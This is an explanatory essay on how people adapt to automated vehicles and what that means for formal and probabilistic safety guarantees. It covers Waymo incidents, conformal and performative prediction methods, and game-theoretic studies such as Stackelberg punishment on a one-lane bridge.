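Before the last three runs with the "automated" car, about half of the participants read that it avoided risks and could predict what others would do. The others read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings. Among those who read the praise, the average gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, a difference of about 14 metres at that speed. The warning had no significant effect, perhaps because participants could see someone sitting in the car and assumed he would take over. In the earlier notation for a driver who learns,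 the praise changed the belief b, and with it the response, while the car's behaviour stayed nearly the same.

Before reading anything about the car, participants who overtook the Prius left an average time gap of 1.7 seconds when pulling back in front of it. After reading the praise, they left 1.3 seconds. The gap shrank over successive encounters among participants who had slowed down behind the car before passing, but showed no such trend among those who overtook without slowing. This is the nearest thing to a learning curve in these studies, but it comes from a single session, and participants may simply have become used to the manoeuvre.

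Soni and colleagues found no difference when participants followed the Prius, although Alhuraish and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of shorter following distances. Soni and colleagues suggest that people in front of an automated car expect it to keep the distance safe, whereas people behind it have to do that themselves. This explanation fits the crosswalk game, since people took less care only where the car would have to prevent the crash.

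Other studies did find that people follow automated cars more closely. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research. Drivers in a Texas A&M University experiment kept shorter headways behind an automated car, and several analyses of recordings from public roads found the same. A later experiment found the effect only in people who already trusted the technology. Critics of the road data add that an automated car's own sensors may give a biased sample, that the drivers being compared are different people, and that automated cars drive differently.

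The last objection matters most for a proof. Suppose a driver follows any smooth, steady car more closely than an erratic one. That driver will follow an automated car closely at the first encounter, before learning anything about it, so the close following is a reaction rather than an adaptation.

The size of any adaptation is still unknown. In a driving-simulator study, *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90 percent of participants changed their behaviour, but in different ways, so the researchers could not give an overall magnitude. According to *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), simulator results are better for comparing groups of drivers than for predicting exact distances on a road. Engineers therefore can't yet get a bound in metres from this research.

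### Standing in the way

Some people have used the stopping rule deliberately. KQED reported that in San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a woman's Waymo and demanded her phone number while the car waited for them to move. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes five men on electric bikes who surrounded a robotaxi in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and told the passenger to open up. They left after about five minutes.

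In January 2026, a man in San Francisco stepped in front of a Waymo with three passengers, punched its windows, tried to lift it and threatened to kill them. The car stayed where it was for about six minutes. According to The Star, Waymo's support staff told the passengers they would not direct the car away while someone was standing close to it. Bystanders began to cheer the man on, which distracted him, and the car drove off once he had moved far enough away. In May, another passenger spent about ten minutes in an immobilised Waymo while two people attacked it and shattered the windscreen, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*.

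The attackers in 2026 may not have set out to exploit the software. An angry man can discover that a car won't move by standing next to it. Their motive makes no difference to a proof. A guarantee that the car never hits anyone would have held throughout, and the attackers affected only liveness.

The attack also put the passengers in danger that a collision proof doesn't cover. If the bad set contains only collisions, a stationary car under attack for six minutes counts as safe. An engineer could add "stationary with an attacker at the window" to the bad set, but then there may be no controller that avoids both dangers, because driving away to protect the passengers may hit the attacker.

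Cars can also get stuck when nobody is trying to stop them, so a count of stalled robotaxis would be a poor measure of how often road users exploit them. On 4 July 2026, Waymos stopped in traffic lanes as crowds and traffic built up around San Francisco's fireworks. Barmann reports that the mayor asked the state for rules on how such cars should handle major events.

Ordinary impatience can harm liveness as much as hostility can. Suppose pedestrians reach a crosswalk at random, one every two seconds on average, and a car needs eight seconds in which nobody steps out. If a share s of pedestrians insist on going first, those pedestrians arrive at a rate of λ = s/2 per second, and the car waits an average of (e^(8λ) − 1)/λ − 8 seconds.

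| Pedestrians who insist on going first | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 s |
| 40% | 12 s |
| 60% | 25 s |
| 80% | 51 s |
| 100% | 99 s |

A car's wait grows much faster than the share of insistent pedestrians. A company's cars could be acceptable in the first year and nearly useless at busy crossings in the third, without a collision or a change to the software.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

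Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, quoted in Bindley's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). He said that this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy streets and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, for example, and a regular passenger told Bindley that they pass closer to other cars than a human driver would.

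Ludwick's explanation is about busy streets, so it doesn't show that Waymo was responding to people who had learned to take advantage of its cars. The cars also kept stopping for people. In March 2026, SFist described them as still very cautious near crosswalks, and the attacks in January and May came after Bindley's article.

No public formal proof covers Waymo's cars, so their history isn't evidence that such a proof failed, but it can illustrate how a proof could go out of use even though its conclusion was never false. Suppose an engineer has proved that a controller K never hits a pedestrian, because K stops for anyone on the crosswalk and stays still until they have left the road. As people learn this, more of them walk out. The proof still holds, since it allowed for any pedestrian, but the car's average wait rises from 4 seconds towards 99. The company then replaces K with a controller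 L, which sets off as soon as the pedestrian has passed the front of the car.

If the pedestrian then drops a phone and turns back, this is harmless under K because the car is still waiting. Under L the car is already moving, and whether it can stop depends on its acceleration, its reaction time and how far away the pedestrian was when the car set off. The proof for K contains none of these calculations. The engineer can keep the old uncertainty set, which already includes people who turn back, but has to compute a new reachable set for L. If that proof fails, the company has to give up some of the time it gained or assume that pedestrians don't turn back.

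A man walking to the gym in San Francisco told Bindley that he was caught off guard when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. He still had habits formed around cars that drove more politely. In the earlier notation, this is roughly f(x, L(x), g_K(x, L(x))), where the new controller L drives among people who expect the old one, K.

Later he and others will get used to L. Some may wait more often, which would shorten the delays. Others may test the car and find that it still stops whenever they step out far enough. The delays would then return, and the company would have a reason to change the controller again. Waymo updates its software regularly, so people may still be adjusting to one version when the next arrives. A city could break the cycle with measures Millard-Ball mentions, such as fences along the pavement, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement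 against jaywalking, though he also describes the alternative of giving city streets over to pedestrians.

The crash figures show no sign that the more assertive cars are more dangerous. In December 2025, Waymo reported 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, and by September 2026 its figure for serious crashes was 95 percent, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). But these company-wide figures combine results from several cities and software versions, and from people who had met the cars hundreds of times and people who had never seen one.

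## What happens to a probabilistic guarantee learned from data?

An engineer who doesn't know how people will behave around a car can record them and calculate a safety margin from the recordings. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, produces such a margin with a guarantee, for example a probability of at least 90 percent that the next pedestrian will stay within it. The guarantee relies on the next pedestrian behaving like the ones in the recordings. But a new margin changes how the car drives, which may change how people respond to the car. Researchers have found ways to carry the guarantee over from one controller to the next if a small change to the controller causes only a small change in people's behaviour.

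### From recordings to a margin

Suppose a program predicts where a pedestrian will be at each moment of the next five seconds. After the encounter, an engineer scores the prediction by measuring the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions, so a high score means a poor prediction. The scores from 99 recorded encounters form a calibration set.

To cover the next pedestrian with 90 percent probability, the engineer sorts the 99 scores and uses the 90th smallest as the margin. Say it is 0.8 metres. With N scores and a permitted failure probability α, the rule is to take the score with rank

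k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Statisticians call this score a quantile, and the probability that the next score is no larger than the margin is the coverage.

The proof ranks the next encounter's score together with the other 99. If the 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of ranking 90th or lower, which means it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original scores. The proof works for any prediction program and any distribution of behaviour, although a bad program makes the margin larger.

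The rank k can't exceed N, so the engineer needs at least 1/α − 1 recorded encounters. That is nine for a failure probability of 10 percent and 999,999 for one in a million. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't overcome the objection of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that measuring very rare failures takes an enormous amount of driving.

The 90 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky set gives too small a margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter guarantee, in which the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the data in hand give at least 90 percent coverage. With 1,000 encounters, this means taking the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st.

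The car's planner then adds the margin to the distance it must keep from a pedestrian. If that distance and the margin are both 0.8 metres, the planner stays 1.6 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position. This step gives a worst-case guarantee because it covers every path within the margin. Only the claim that people stay within the margin is probabilistic.

### The margin changes the data

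Suppose the recordings show pedestrians around a car whose controller kept a margin of 2 metres. With the new margin of 0.8 metres, the planner drives closer to people, and pedestrians who used to walk straight on may hurry, stop or step back. The next score no longer comes from the same distribution as the other 99, so the scores are not exchangeable. The engineer can make new recordings and calculate a new margin, but that changes the controller again and makes the new recordings out of date too.

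Machine-learning researchers call this feedback loop performative prediction, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. Applicants learn what the bank looks at and change their payment habits, so the patterns in the bank's old data no longer hold.

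The central concept is the distribution map D, which assigns to each model or controller θ the distribution D(θ) of data that people produce once θ is in use. For a car with controller K, D(K) describes traffic in which drivers follow the rule g_K. A policy θ is stable if no other policy would do better on data from D(θ). It is optimal if it does at least as well on data from D(θ) as any other policy θ′ does on data from D(θ′).

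A stable policy can be a bad one. Take a polite and an assertive controller, with invented costs that combine delay and discomfort.

| | People used to the polite car | People used to the assertive car |
|---|---|---|
| Polite car | 10 | 4 |
| Assertive car | 12 | 6 |

The assertive car has to brake hard when people step out, and its rough driving gains nothing when they wait. The polite controller is stable because, among people used to it, its cost is 10 and the assertive controller's would be 12. The assertive controller is optimal because its cost is 6 among people used to it, but it isn't stable. A company that studied recordings made around the assertive car would conclude that a polite car would have a cost of 4. It would switch, people would start stepping out, and the cost would rise to 10 and stay there. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, since taking both boxes is stable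 even though taking one is optimal.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable solutions can be far from optimal, and give conditions under which an algorithm can search for the optimum directly. That search is harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, checking that a model is stable takes only the data it produces, while checking that it is optimal means comparing it with every other model, each evaluated on the data it produces itself. For a car, each comparison would mean driving another controller among people until they had got used to it.

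Repeated retraining reaches a stable point under certain conditions, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) summarizes as εβ/γ < 1. Here ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, β is how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data, and γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Retraining is then a contraction, meaning that each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most this ratio. With a ratio of 0.5, a distance of 8 shrinks to at most 4, then 2, then 1. *Performative Prediction* shows that retraining may never settle if the loss is not smooth or not curved enough, or if the data respond too strongly.

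The basic distribution map also leaves out the effects of earlier models. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that people in it respond to each model as if it were the first one anybody had used. It can't represent a pedestrian who still expects the car to drive as it did last month, although some later versions of the theory add a state that carries over.

### A margin for the next controller

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every controller the car uses, including those used before the process settles. The car runs in episodes and keeps one controller throughout each. During an episode, the engineer records, say, 1,000 encounters and calculates the quantile q. The engineer then chooses the radius r, which is the margin for the next episode.

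In their model, a fixed function gives the pedestrian's next position. Its inputs are the pedestrian's current position, the car's state and action, and a random term for the pedestrian's intentions. They assume that this function is Lipschitz continuous, which means that a change in the inputs changes the output by at most a constant times as much. Applying this limit step by step over the whole encounter gives a sensitivity bound B. If no command in the car's plan changes by more than Δ, the pedestrian's position never changes by more than BΔ. The score can't change by more than BΔ either, so a radius is large enough for the new controller if

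r_new ≥ q + B × (largest change in any command).

The last term inflates the radius to allow for people's response to the update. But the engineer can't calculate it yet, because the new commands depend on the new radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore assume another limit, P, on how much the planner's commands change per metre of radius. The product κ = BP is the gain. It says how many metres people's behaviour can shift for each metre by which the radius changes:

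r_new ≥ q + κ |r_new − r_old|.

The smallest radius that satisfies this is

r_new = (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r_old,

r_new = (q − κ r_old)/(1 − κ) if q > r_old.

Suppose the old radius is 2.0 metres, the new quantile is 0.8 metres and the gain is 0.25. The new radius is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 metres. The radius has shrunk by 0.96 metres, so behaviour can shift by up to 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 metres. The new radius allows for this shift, since 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04. A radius of 0.8 metres would leave no margin for it. If the next recordings gave a quantile of 1.2 metres, the radius would have to grow again, to about 1.25 metres.

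With a level of confidence in the calibration data that the engineer chooses, the next controller is safe in each episode with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the planner can find a plan with enough clearance. The procedure has to start from a radius already known to be safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest one large enough for any controller the car might use. This is in effect a worst-case guarantee, which the engineer can then use the data to relax.

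The guarantees in their studies are far too weak for road use. With α at 10 percent, up to one encounter in ten may violate the safety distance. The 95 percent confidence in that limit applies to each episode separately. Over 20 episodes, the 5 percent chances of exceeding the limit can add up to 100 percent, so the theorem can't assure the engineer that all 20 controllers stayed within it.

The formulas require a gain κ below 1. If the quantile exceeds the old radius, the radius has to grow, and each metre of growth may shift people's behaviour by another κ metres. With a gain of 1 or more, the radius never catches up. Proving that the radius settles requires a gain below 1/3, though the safety guarantee doesn't depend on it settling. Sampling error aside, the bound on the radius's distance from its final value is multiplied each episode by 2κ/(1 − κ) when the radius grows and by 2κ/(1 +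 κ) when it shrinks. The first factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3, while the second is below 1 for any gain below 1.

### Simulated pedestrians and drones

In the first of two simulations, a car had to get past a pedestrian who walked at a steady pace and moved away from the car when it came near. The program that predicted the pedestrian's path was deliberately designed without this avoidance. Under the inflated rule, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value and settled at about 0.78. Throughout, the pedestrian stayed within the radius in at least 90 percent of runs, which was the target.

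The researchers also tried naive recalibration, which uses each new quantile as the next radius without inflating it. Coverage fell to near zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had stopped changing. The drop follows from the pedestrian's formula, in which a car pushes the pedestrian aside at a speed of 0.1 from 3 units away and 0.5 from 1 unit away. While the car kept its distance, pedestrians hardly deviated from the predicted path, so the scores were small. The naive rule turned those scores into a small radius, which let the car come close, and nearly every pedestrian then moved further than the radius allowed.

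Low coverage doesn't necessarily mean a collision. These pedestrians left the predicted path by moving away from the car, which is about the safest way for a prediction to be wrong. A pedestrian who has learned that the car yields would move toward it instead.

In the second simulation, a drone flew among five others. Its radius shrank from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and to about 1 metre after five. Naive recalibration caused no collapse, and the drone had no collisions under any of the rules. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say this is because the other drones had learned to fly among drones that avoid collisions, so they barely changed course when this one's radius changed. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether the inflated radius is needed.

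It used a gain of 0.6, for which the factor 2κ/(1 − κ) is 3, so the theorem did not predict that the radius would settle. The radius settled anyway, probably because it was mostly shrinking, for which the factor is 0.75.

In both simulations, the others followed the same rule throughout and did not adapt, so the method only had to handle reactions missing from the old recordings.

Even for reactions, using the guarantee requires knowing the gain. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for B, but its value grows exponentially with the length of the encounter. If a small difference grows by 5 percent per step, it is about 11 times as large after 50 steps and 130 times as large after 100. They suggest trying a range of radii and using the steepest change observed, which somewhat lowers the confidence of the guarantee. On a road, this would mean testing controllers among people before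 knowing whether the controllers are safe. It could also miss a jump between two of the radii tried.

### A guarantee for the end point

Binny and Dixit also alternate between calibrating and updating the controller, but they prove safety only for the controller at which the process settles. Each round has two steps: calibration computes a margin from a distribution of behaviour, and the controller using that margin causes a new distribution. Suppose each step changes its output by at most a constant times the change in its input. If the product of the two constants is below 1, the combined process is a contraction and converges to a single distribution that reproduces itself. At that point the recordings come from the controller in use, so ordinary conformal prediction applies again.

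They tested this in simulations in which each agent had to reach its goal. A run counted as a success if the agent arrived within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Method | Two agents: success | Two agents: collisions | Three agents: success | Three agents: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 57% | 43% | 24.5% | 35.2% |
| One calibration | 90.5% | 0% | 88.5% | 2.3% |
| Repeated calibration | 96.5% | 0.5% | 87.5% | 1.0% |
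| Repeated calibration and retraining of the predictor | 97% | 1.5% | 97% | 0% |

A single calibration produced a margin so large with two agents that some runs ended in deadlock. With three agents, the margin was too small, and 40 percent of positions fell outside it rather than the target of 10 percent.

The method gives no guarantee for the rounds before the end, and collisions can increase during them. In the two-agent runs with repeated calibration, there were no collisions in the first calibrated round, but 6.5 percent of runs ended in a collision in the second round, falling to 0.5 percent by the fourth. A company using this method on a road would have to drive the second controller among people to reach the fourth. Binny and Dixit dampen such swings by moving only part of the way to each new margin.

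The three-agent simulation comes closer to adaptation because all three agents used margins calculated from data, so the others also changed their rules. Repeated calibration met the stopping criterion after four rounds, but the margins began to move again when Binny and Dixit let it continue. They concluded that the fixed point was unstable, so a margin that has stopped changing may start again. The version that also retrained its predictor did settle.

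### Other ways to limit the shift

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the inflated radius to teams of cooperating robots. In one simulation, six drones carried a load together, and the margin covered errors in the force that each applied. The researchers calculated from the drones' control equations that an error could change by at most 0.106 per unit of margin for light drones and 0.324 for heavy ones. No pair of simulated missions exceeded these limits. Coverage was 99.9 and 96.1 percent against a target of 90 percent. If no new margin meets the requirement, the team returns to its cautious starting margin.

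The sensitivity premise is easy to believe here, because the same engineers wrote the rules for every agent. Nobody has control equations for pedestrians.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and limits how much more often a new policy may take any given action. It estimates the new policy's risk by reweighting the old recordings. Suppose the old car yielded in 90 percent of encounters and the new one will yield in half. Each recorded encounter in which the car kept going then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each one in which it yielded counts about 0.56 times. This accounts well for people's reactions to each action, because the recordings include them. But the method assumes that the environment stays the same, and people who come to expect a car that yields half the time may respond differently to the same action. The paper's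 experiments include medical question answering and molecule design, where the molecules don't adapt to the policy.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) address changes with a visible cause in *When Environments Shift*. They train a generative model of how behaviour varies with something observable, such as traffic density. The car measures the current density and calculates its margin from synthetic data for that density, with an allowance for errors in the generative model. A company might use the number of months since launch as the observable variable, but it would need recordings from month twelve to train the model for that month.

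### When a small update flips a decision

Smoothness fails wherever people make a yes-or-no choice. Pedestrians might, for example, wait at the kerb if a car 20 metres away is doing at least 8 m/s and cross if it is slower. Under the old controller, the car arrives at 8.1 m/s and everybody waits. An update lowers the speed to 7.9 m/s, so everybody crosses and ends up 3 metres from where the car predicted, outside the radius of 1.04 metres. The sensitivity B would have to be at least 15 metres per m/s to cover this change, and at least 150 if the speeds had been 8.01 and 7.99, so no finite B is large enough for every update.

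These pedestrians are only reacting, since their rule never changes, but adaptation produces jumps too. In the crosswalk game, the best response switches from waiting to crossing when the car's chance of yielding passes about 98 percent, so a tiny change in the car's policy can reverse what an experienced pedestrian does. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same objection to earlier work, that others' behaviour is often discontinuous and even chaotic when they best-respond. Binny and Dixit also acknowledge the limit, justifying their smoothness assumption for cases in which the planner's constraints vary "without abrupt switching".

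One reply is that people differ. If some pedestrians will cross in front of a car going 9 m/s and others only once it slows to 6 m/s, a small change in the car's speed affects just a few of them, and the population as a whole responds gradually. This helps with Binny and Dixit's condition, which concerns distributions, but not with Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' bound, which has to hold for each individual encounter.

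Even with a gradual population, the margin can jump. Suppose pedestrians who wait have scores of up to 0.8 metres, with many of them right at 0.8, and those who cross have scores of 3 metres. A 90 percent margin is then 0.8 metres if 9 percent cross and 3 metres if 11 percent cross. Binny and Dixit measure the difference between two distributions by how far behaviour has to move on average to turn one into the other. Here, 2 percent of people move by 2.2 metres, an average of 0.044 metres, while the margin moves by 2.2 metres, 50 times as much. Their contraction argument fails with a factor that large unless people hardly respond to the margin at all. An engineer can avoid the jump by starting with a margin of 3 metres, which covers both choices. The margin then works like an uncertainty set, and the car is slower.

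Some results need no smoothness. Farina and Perdomo show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) that a company can reach stability for any distribution map, however abrupt, if it uses a mixture of models. The company retrains for T rounds with a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. It then picks one of the T models at random. By the definition of regret,

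average loss of θ_t on D(θ_t) ≤ average loss of any fixed θ on D(θ_t) + regret/T.

A mixture is stable when this inequality holds, meaning that no fixed model would do much better on the data the mixture produces. The earlier smoothness assumption excluded cases in medicine and education where people act once a prediction passes a threshold.

The comparison uses ordinary regret, which leaves out how people would respond to the alternative θ, so the mixture can be stable and still much worse than a policy the company never tried.

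The result also weakens for controllers. Mandal studies performative reinforcement learning, in which a policy influences its surroundings, changing both its rewards and what happens next. Without any smoothness, a mixture can still reach local stability, which weights possible improvements by how often the current policy visits each state. But global stability, in which no other policy would do better overall, may be impossible. Mandal constructs an example with perfect local stability in which every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

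Mandal gets closer to global stability with a bound on the total range over which the policy can change the transition probabilities. Part of the gap to global stability remains, and one of his lower bounds shows that some gap is unavoidable when the learner's only data are trajectories of its own policy. Like an uncertainty set, the bound on the range limits how far the surroundings can change, but not how suddenly.

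Using mixtures in traffic raises another problem. In Mandal's model, the company draws a policy at the start of each episode, and the surroundings respond to that policy. But a driver who meets the car can't see which policy the company drew, and so is more likely to respond to the mixture as a whole, a case Mandal leaves out.

Chen and Huang instead aim for an optimal policy, and theirs is the first algorithm proved to reach one in polynomial time. It tries slightly different policies, measures how well each does once the surroundings have responded, and moves in the better direction. This requires the surroundings to respond smoothly. If their response changes abruptly at some threshold, comparing two nearby policies would show no effect unless the threshold lay between them, in which case the effect would look enormous.

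### When people change and the controller doesn't

The inflated radius allows for a shift only when the controller changes. If the engineer keeps the same controller, the extra term is zero, even though people may keep learning about that controller for months.

The earlier two-state driver model shows how fast coverage can fall. Suppose the engineer calibrates a margin on first encounters, when every driver is cautious, and the margin doesn't cover bold drivers. With the controller that always yields, coverage drops from 100 percent to 33 percent by the sixth encounter.

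Calibration scores may not be exchangeable if people adapt to the car during recording. Exchangeability means that the order of the scores carries no information, but if the same commuters meet the car every day, their scores may be higher in the last week than in the first. An engineer can check for this by comparing early and late scores. A clear trend shows that the scores are not exchangeable. Finding no trend is weaker evidence that the guarantee will hold, because people may start to change after the recordings end.

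The guarantees in this section lose different things in the two cases.

| Guarantee | Others switch abruptly after an update | Others learn while the controller stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| No collision as long as others stay within the margin | Holds | Holds |
| Coverage for the controller that produced the recordings | Holds for that controller | Lost once behaviour has changed |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues: safety after each update | Lost, because no finite gain exists | Lost, because the radius includes nothing for it |
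| Binny and Dixit: safety at the fixed point | Holds there, but the process may never get there | Lost, because the fixed point moves |
| Farina and Perdomo: a stable mixture | Holds, for average loss | Lost, because the map has no memory |

An engineer could add an allowance for learning. If people's scores can rise by at most d metres between one calibration and the next, the radius has to satisfy

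r_new ≥ q + κ |r_new − r_old| + d.

With d = 0.1, the radius in the worked example increases from 1.04 to 1.12 metres. Calibrating more often would make d smaller, as long as each round still has enough recordings. But the engineer can't determine d from past recordings, because people may start to change faster than they have so far. The value has to come from a model of how people learn, or from a limit on what they would be willing to do even if they knew everything about the car.

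## Can a model of what others want replace the worst case?

An engineer who knows what drivers want can predict how they will adapt to a controller before it is deployed. The engineer can then ignore behaviour that wouldn't benefit the driver, and design a less cautious controller than the worst case would require. This approach assumes that people pursue certain goals competently, instead of assuming that they stay within certain limits. The new assumption is often good enough for predicting delays, but it is a weak basis for proving that a car can't crash.

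### What caution costs

In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Brice (2026) imagines that all the world's drivers conspire to kill the passenger of a self-driving car. The car's best policy would then be to stay locked in a garage.

An ordinary merge has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a car needs three seconds to enter a roundabout while another car approaches at 8 m/s. In that time, the approaching car covers 24 metres at constant speed, 37.5 metres if its driver speeds up at 3 m/s², and 15 metres if the driver eases off at 2 m/s². If gaps follow an exponential distribution with an average of 15 metres, the entering car can use 37 percent of them if it can count on drivers to ease off, but only 8 percent if it guards against drivers who speed up.

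A dense crowd may leave no usable gap. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls worst-case planning a known cause of the freezing robot problem in such crowds. Stopping can also confuse people. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes an airport robot that halted for a few seconds for no visible reason. The people in front of it began to walk around it on both sides, then had to hurry out of its way when it started moving again.

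### Best responses and commitment

Let V_R(K, g) be the car's payoff, and V_H(K, g) the driver's, when the car uses controller K and the driver uses response rule g. A best response to K is a rule M(K) that gives the driver at least as high a payoff as any other rule:

V_H(K, M(K)) ≥ V_H(K, g) for every g.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody gains by changing alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The leader chooses the K that maximises V_R(K, M(K)).

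A deployed controller resembles a leader because its software stays the same until the next update and people can watch it before deciding how to treat it. M(K) is then a prediction of g_K, the rule that drivers settle on around K. Recordings made around K can't show how drivers would adapt to another controller L, but the engineer can predict this by computing M(L) from the same payoffs.

Commitment also makes threats believable. Brice describes two people who take turns to sign a document and earn money only if both sign. If each plans never to sign, neither can gain by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But once the first person has signed, the second would lose money by refusing, so the plan to refuse is an empty threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible series of moves. A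 program can make a threat believable when a person couldn't, because it will carry out the threat even when doing so leads to a worse outcome.

Engineers usually have to estimate the driver's payoffs. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes recording people in a driving simulator and finding the weights on features, such as distance from other cars, that make their driving look approximately optimal. The car then plans as the leader. For example, it may edge into a lane because the model predicts that the driver behind will slow down.

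The comparison with a leader isn't exact. Drivers see what a car does, not its code, and may need many encounters to work out its policy. If the company keeps changing the software in response to how people treat its cars, it becomes a player too and isn't committed to any single K.

### Bullying on a one-lane bridge

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether a car could use commitment to stop people from taking advantage of it. They built an online game in which a participant and a self-driving car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that starts noticeably closer has the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them. Each round paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds the participant took to cross.

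In the control group, the self-driving car followed a cautious policy. It waited when the participant had the right of way. When it had the right of way itself, it started to cross but backed off if the participant drove onto the bridge. Cooper and colleagues counted this as bullying if the participant then finished first or kept the car from finishing within the 26-second limit.

In the experimental group, the car behaved the same way until a participant bullied it. In the next round, it drove onto the bridge and crawled across, blocking that participant for about 18 seconds. It returned to the cautious policy once the participant had behaved fairly for a round. It honked while a participant was bullying it and throughout each punishment round.

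The control group had 18 people and the experimental group had 37. About 15 percent never bullied the car and so never saw a difference between the two policies. Cooper and colleagues compared the others.

| | Control | Experimental |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied the car at least once | 16 | 31 |
| Bullied it only once | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied it more than once | 16 | 17 |

A difference this large would arise by chance less than 0.2 percent of the time. Most people in the experimental group stopped after a few punishments, while those in the control group kept going. Control participants usually needed several rounds to discover that the car would back off, and then tended to exploit this at every opportunity, so they were adapting to the car and not just reacting to it. In the control group, 32 percent called their own driving fair, compared with 73 percent in the experimental group.

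The horn may explain part of the effect. Cooper and colleagues found informally that participants didn't understand why the car was blocking them unless it honked, and the experiment had no group that was punished without the horn. In the exit survey, participants mainly mentioned the slow crossing. One wrote that any gain was lost in the next round "as the car went agonizingly slow".

The setting was also small and artificial. Participants played for cents, couldn't get hurt, and met the same car again straight away. To punish a driver, a robotaxi would have to recognise that driver at a later meeting, and blocking a real bridge would also punish everyone else in the queue.

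### The best policy for the leader is to bully

Cooper and colleagues computed the punishment from a simplified game in which each car has four positions and each step costs a cent. Their results imply that the driver earns 12 cents when the car yields and 10 cents when the car goes first. The table assumes that the car's payoffs mirror the driver's.

| Car's policy | Driver's best response | Driver earns | Car earns |
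|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | Go first | 12 cents | 10 cents |
| Always go first | Wait | 10 cents | 12 cents |
| Go first and spend nine steps on the bridge | Wait | 2 cents | 4 cents |

The game has two simple Nash equilibria. In one, the car always yields and the driver goes first. In the other, they swap roles. Neither side gains by changing alone, because if both insist on going first they get stuck on the bridge, and if both wait they waste time. A leader can pick the equilibrium it prefers by committing to it. The car does best by always going first, so in the Stackelberg equilibrium it bullies the driver, going first even when the driver has the right of way.

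Nothing in the payoffs prevents this, because they count only time. Cooper and colleagues therefore wrote the right-of-way rules into the cautious policy by hand and used optimisation only for the punishment. What they call a Stackelberg punishment is the controller that solves

maximise V_R(K, M(K)) subject to V_H(K, M(K)) ≤ θ,

where θ is a cap on the driver's earnings. With θ at 2 cents, the car blocks the bridge for nine steps. With θ at 10 cents or more, the cap has no effect and the car goes back to bullying. (The paper lists yielding as the solution for caps of 12 cents and above, but this contradicts the formula, since raising a cap never rules bullying out.)

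The punishment should work on a driver who cares only about money. Bullying gains the driver 2 cents in the current round but costs 8 or 10 cents in the next, when the driver earns 2 cents instead of 10 or 12. Bullying therefore pays only in the twentieth round, because no punishment follows it. Against the cautious car, it pays in all ten rounds in which the car has the right of way.

The punishment never involves a collision, so the car's safety doesn't depend on this prediction about drivers. If the prediction is wrong, the car only loses time.

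### Influence that wears off

A car that plans as a leader can also fail when it meets the same driver repeatedly. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, point out that most such planners assume a person will always respond to the same manoeuvre in the same way. When a car cuts in ahead of someone, the planner predicts that the person will slow down. This is right the first few times, but after several merges the driver may speed up to block the next one. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) reports that an autonomous car planning under this assumption lost influence over time, with both online and in-person participants.

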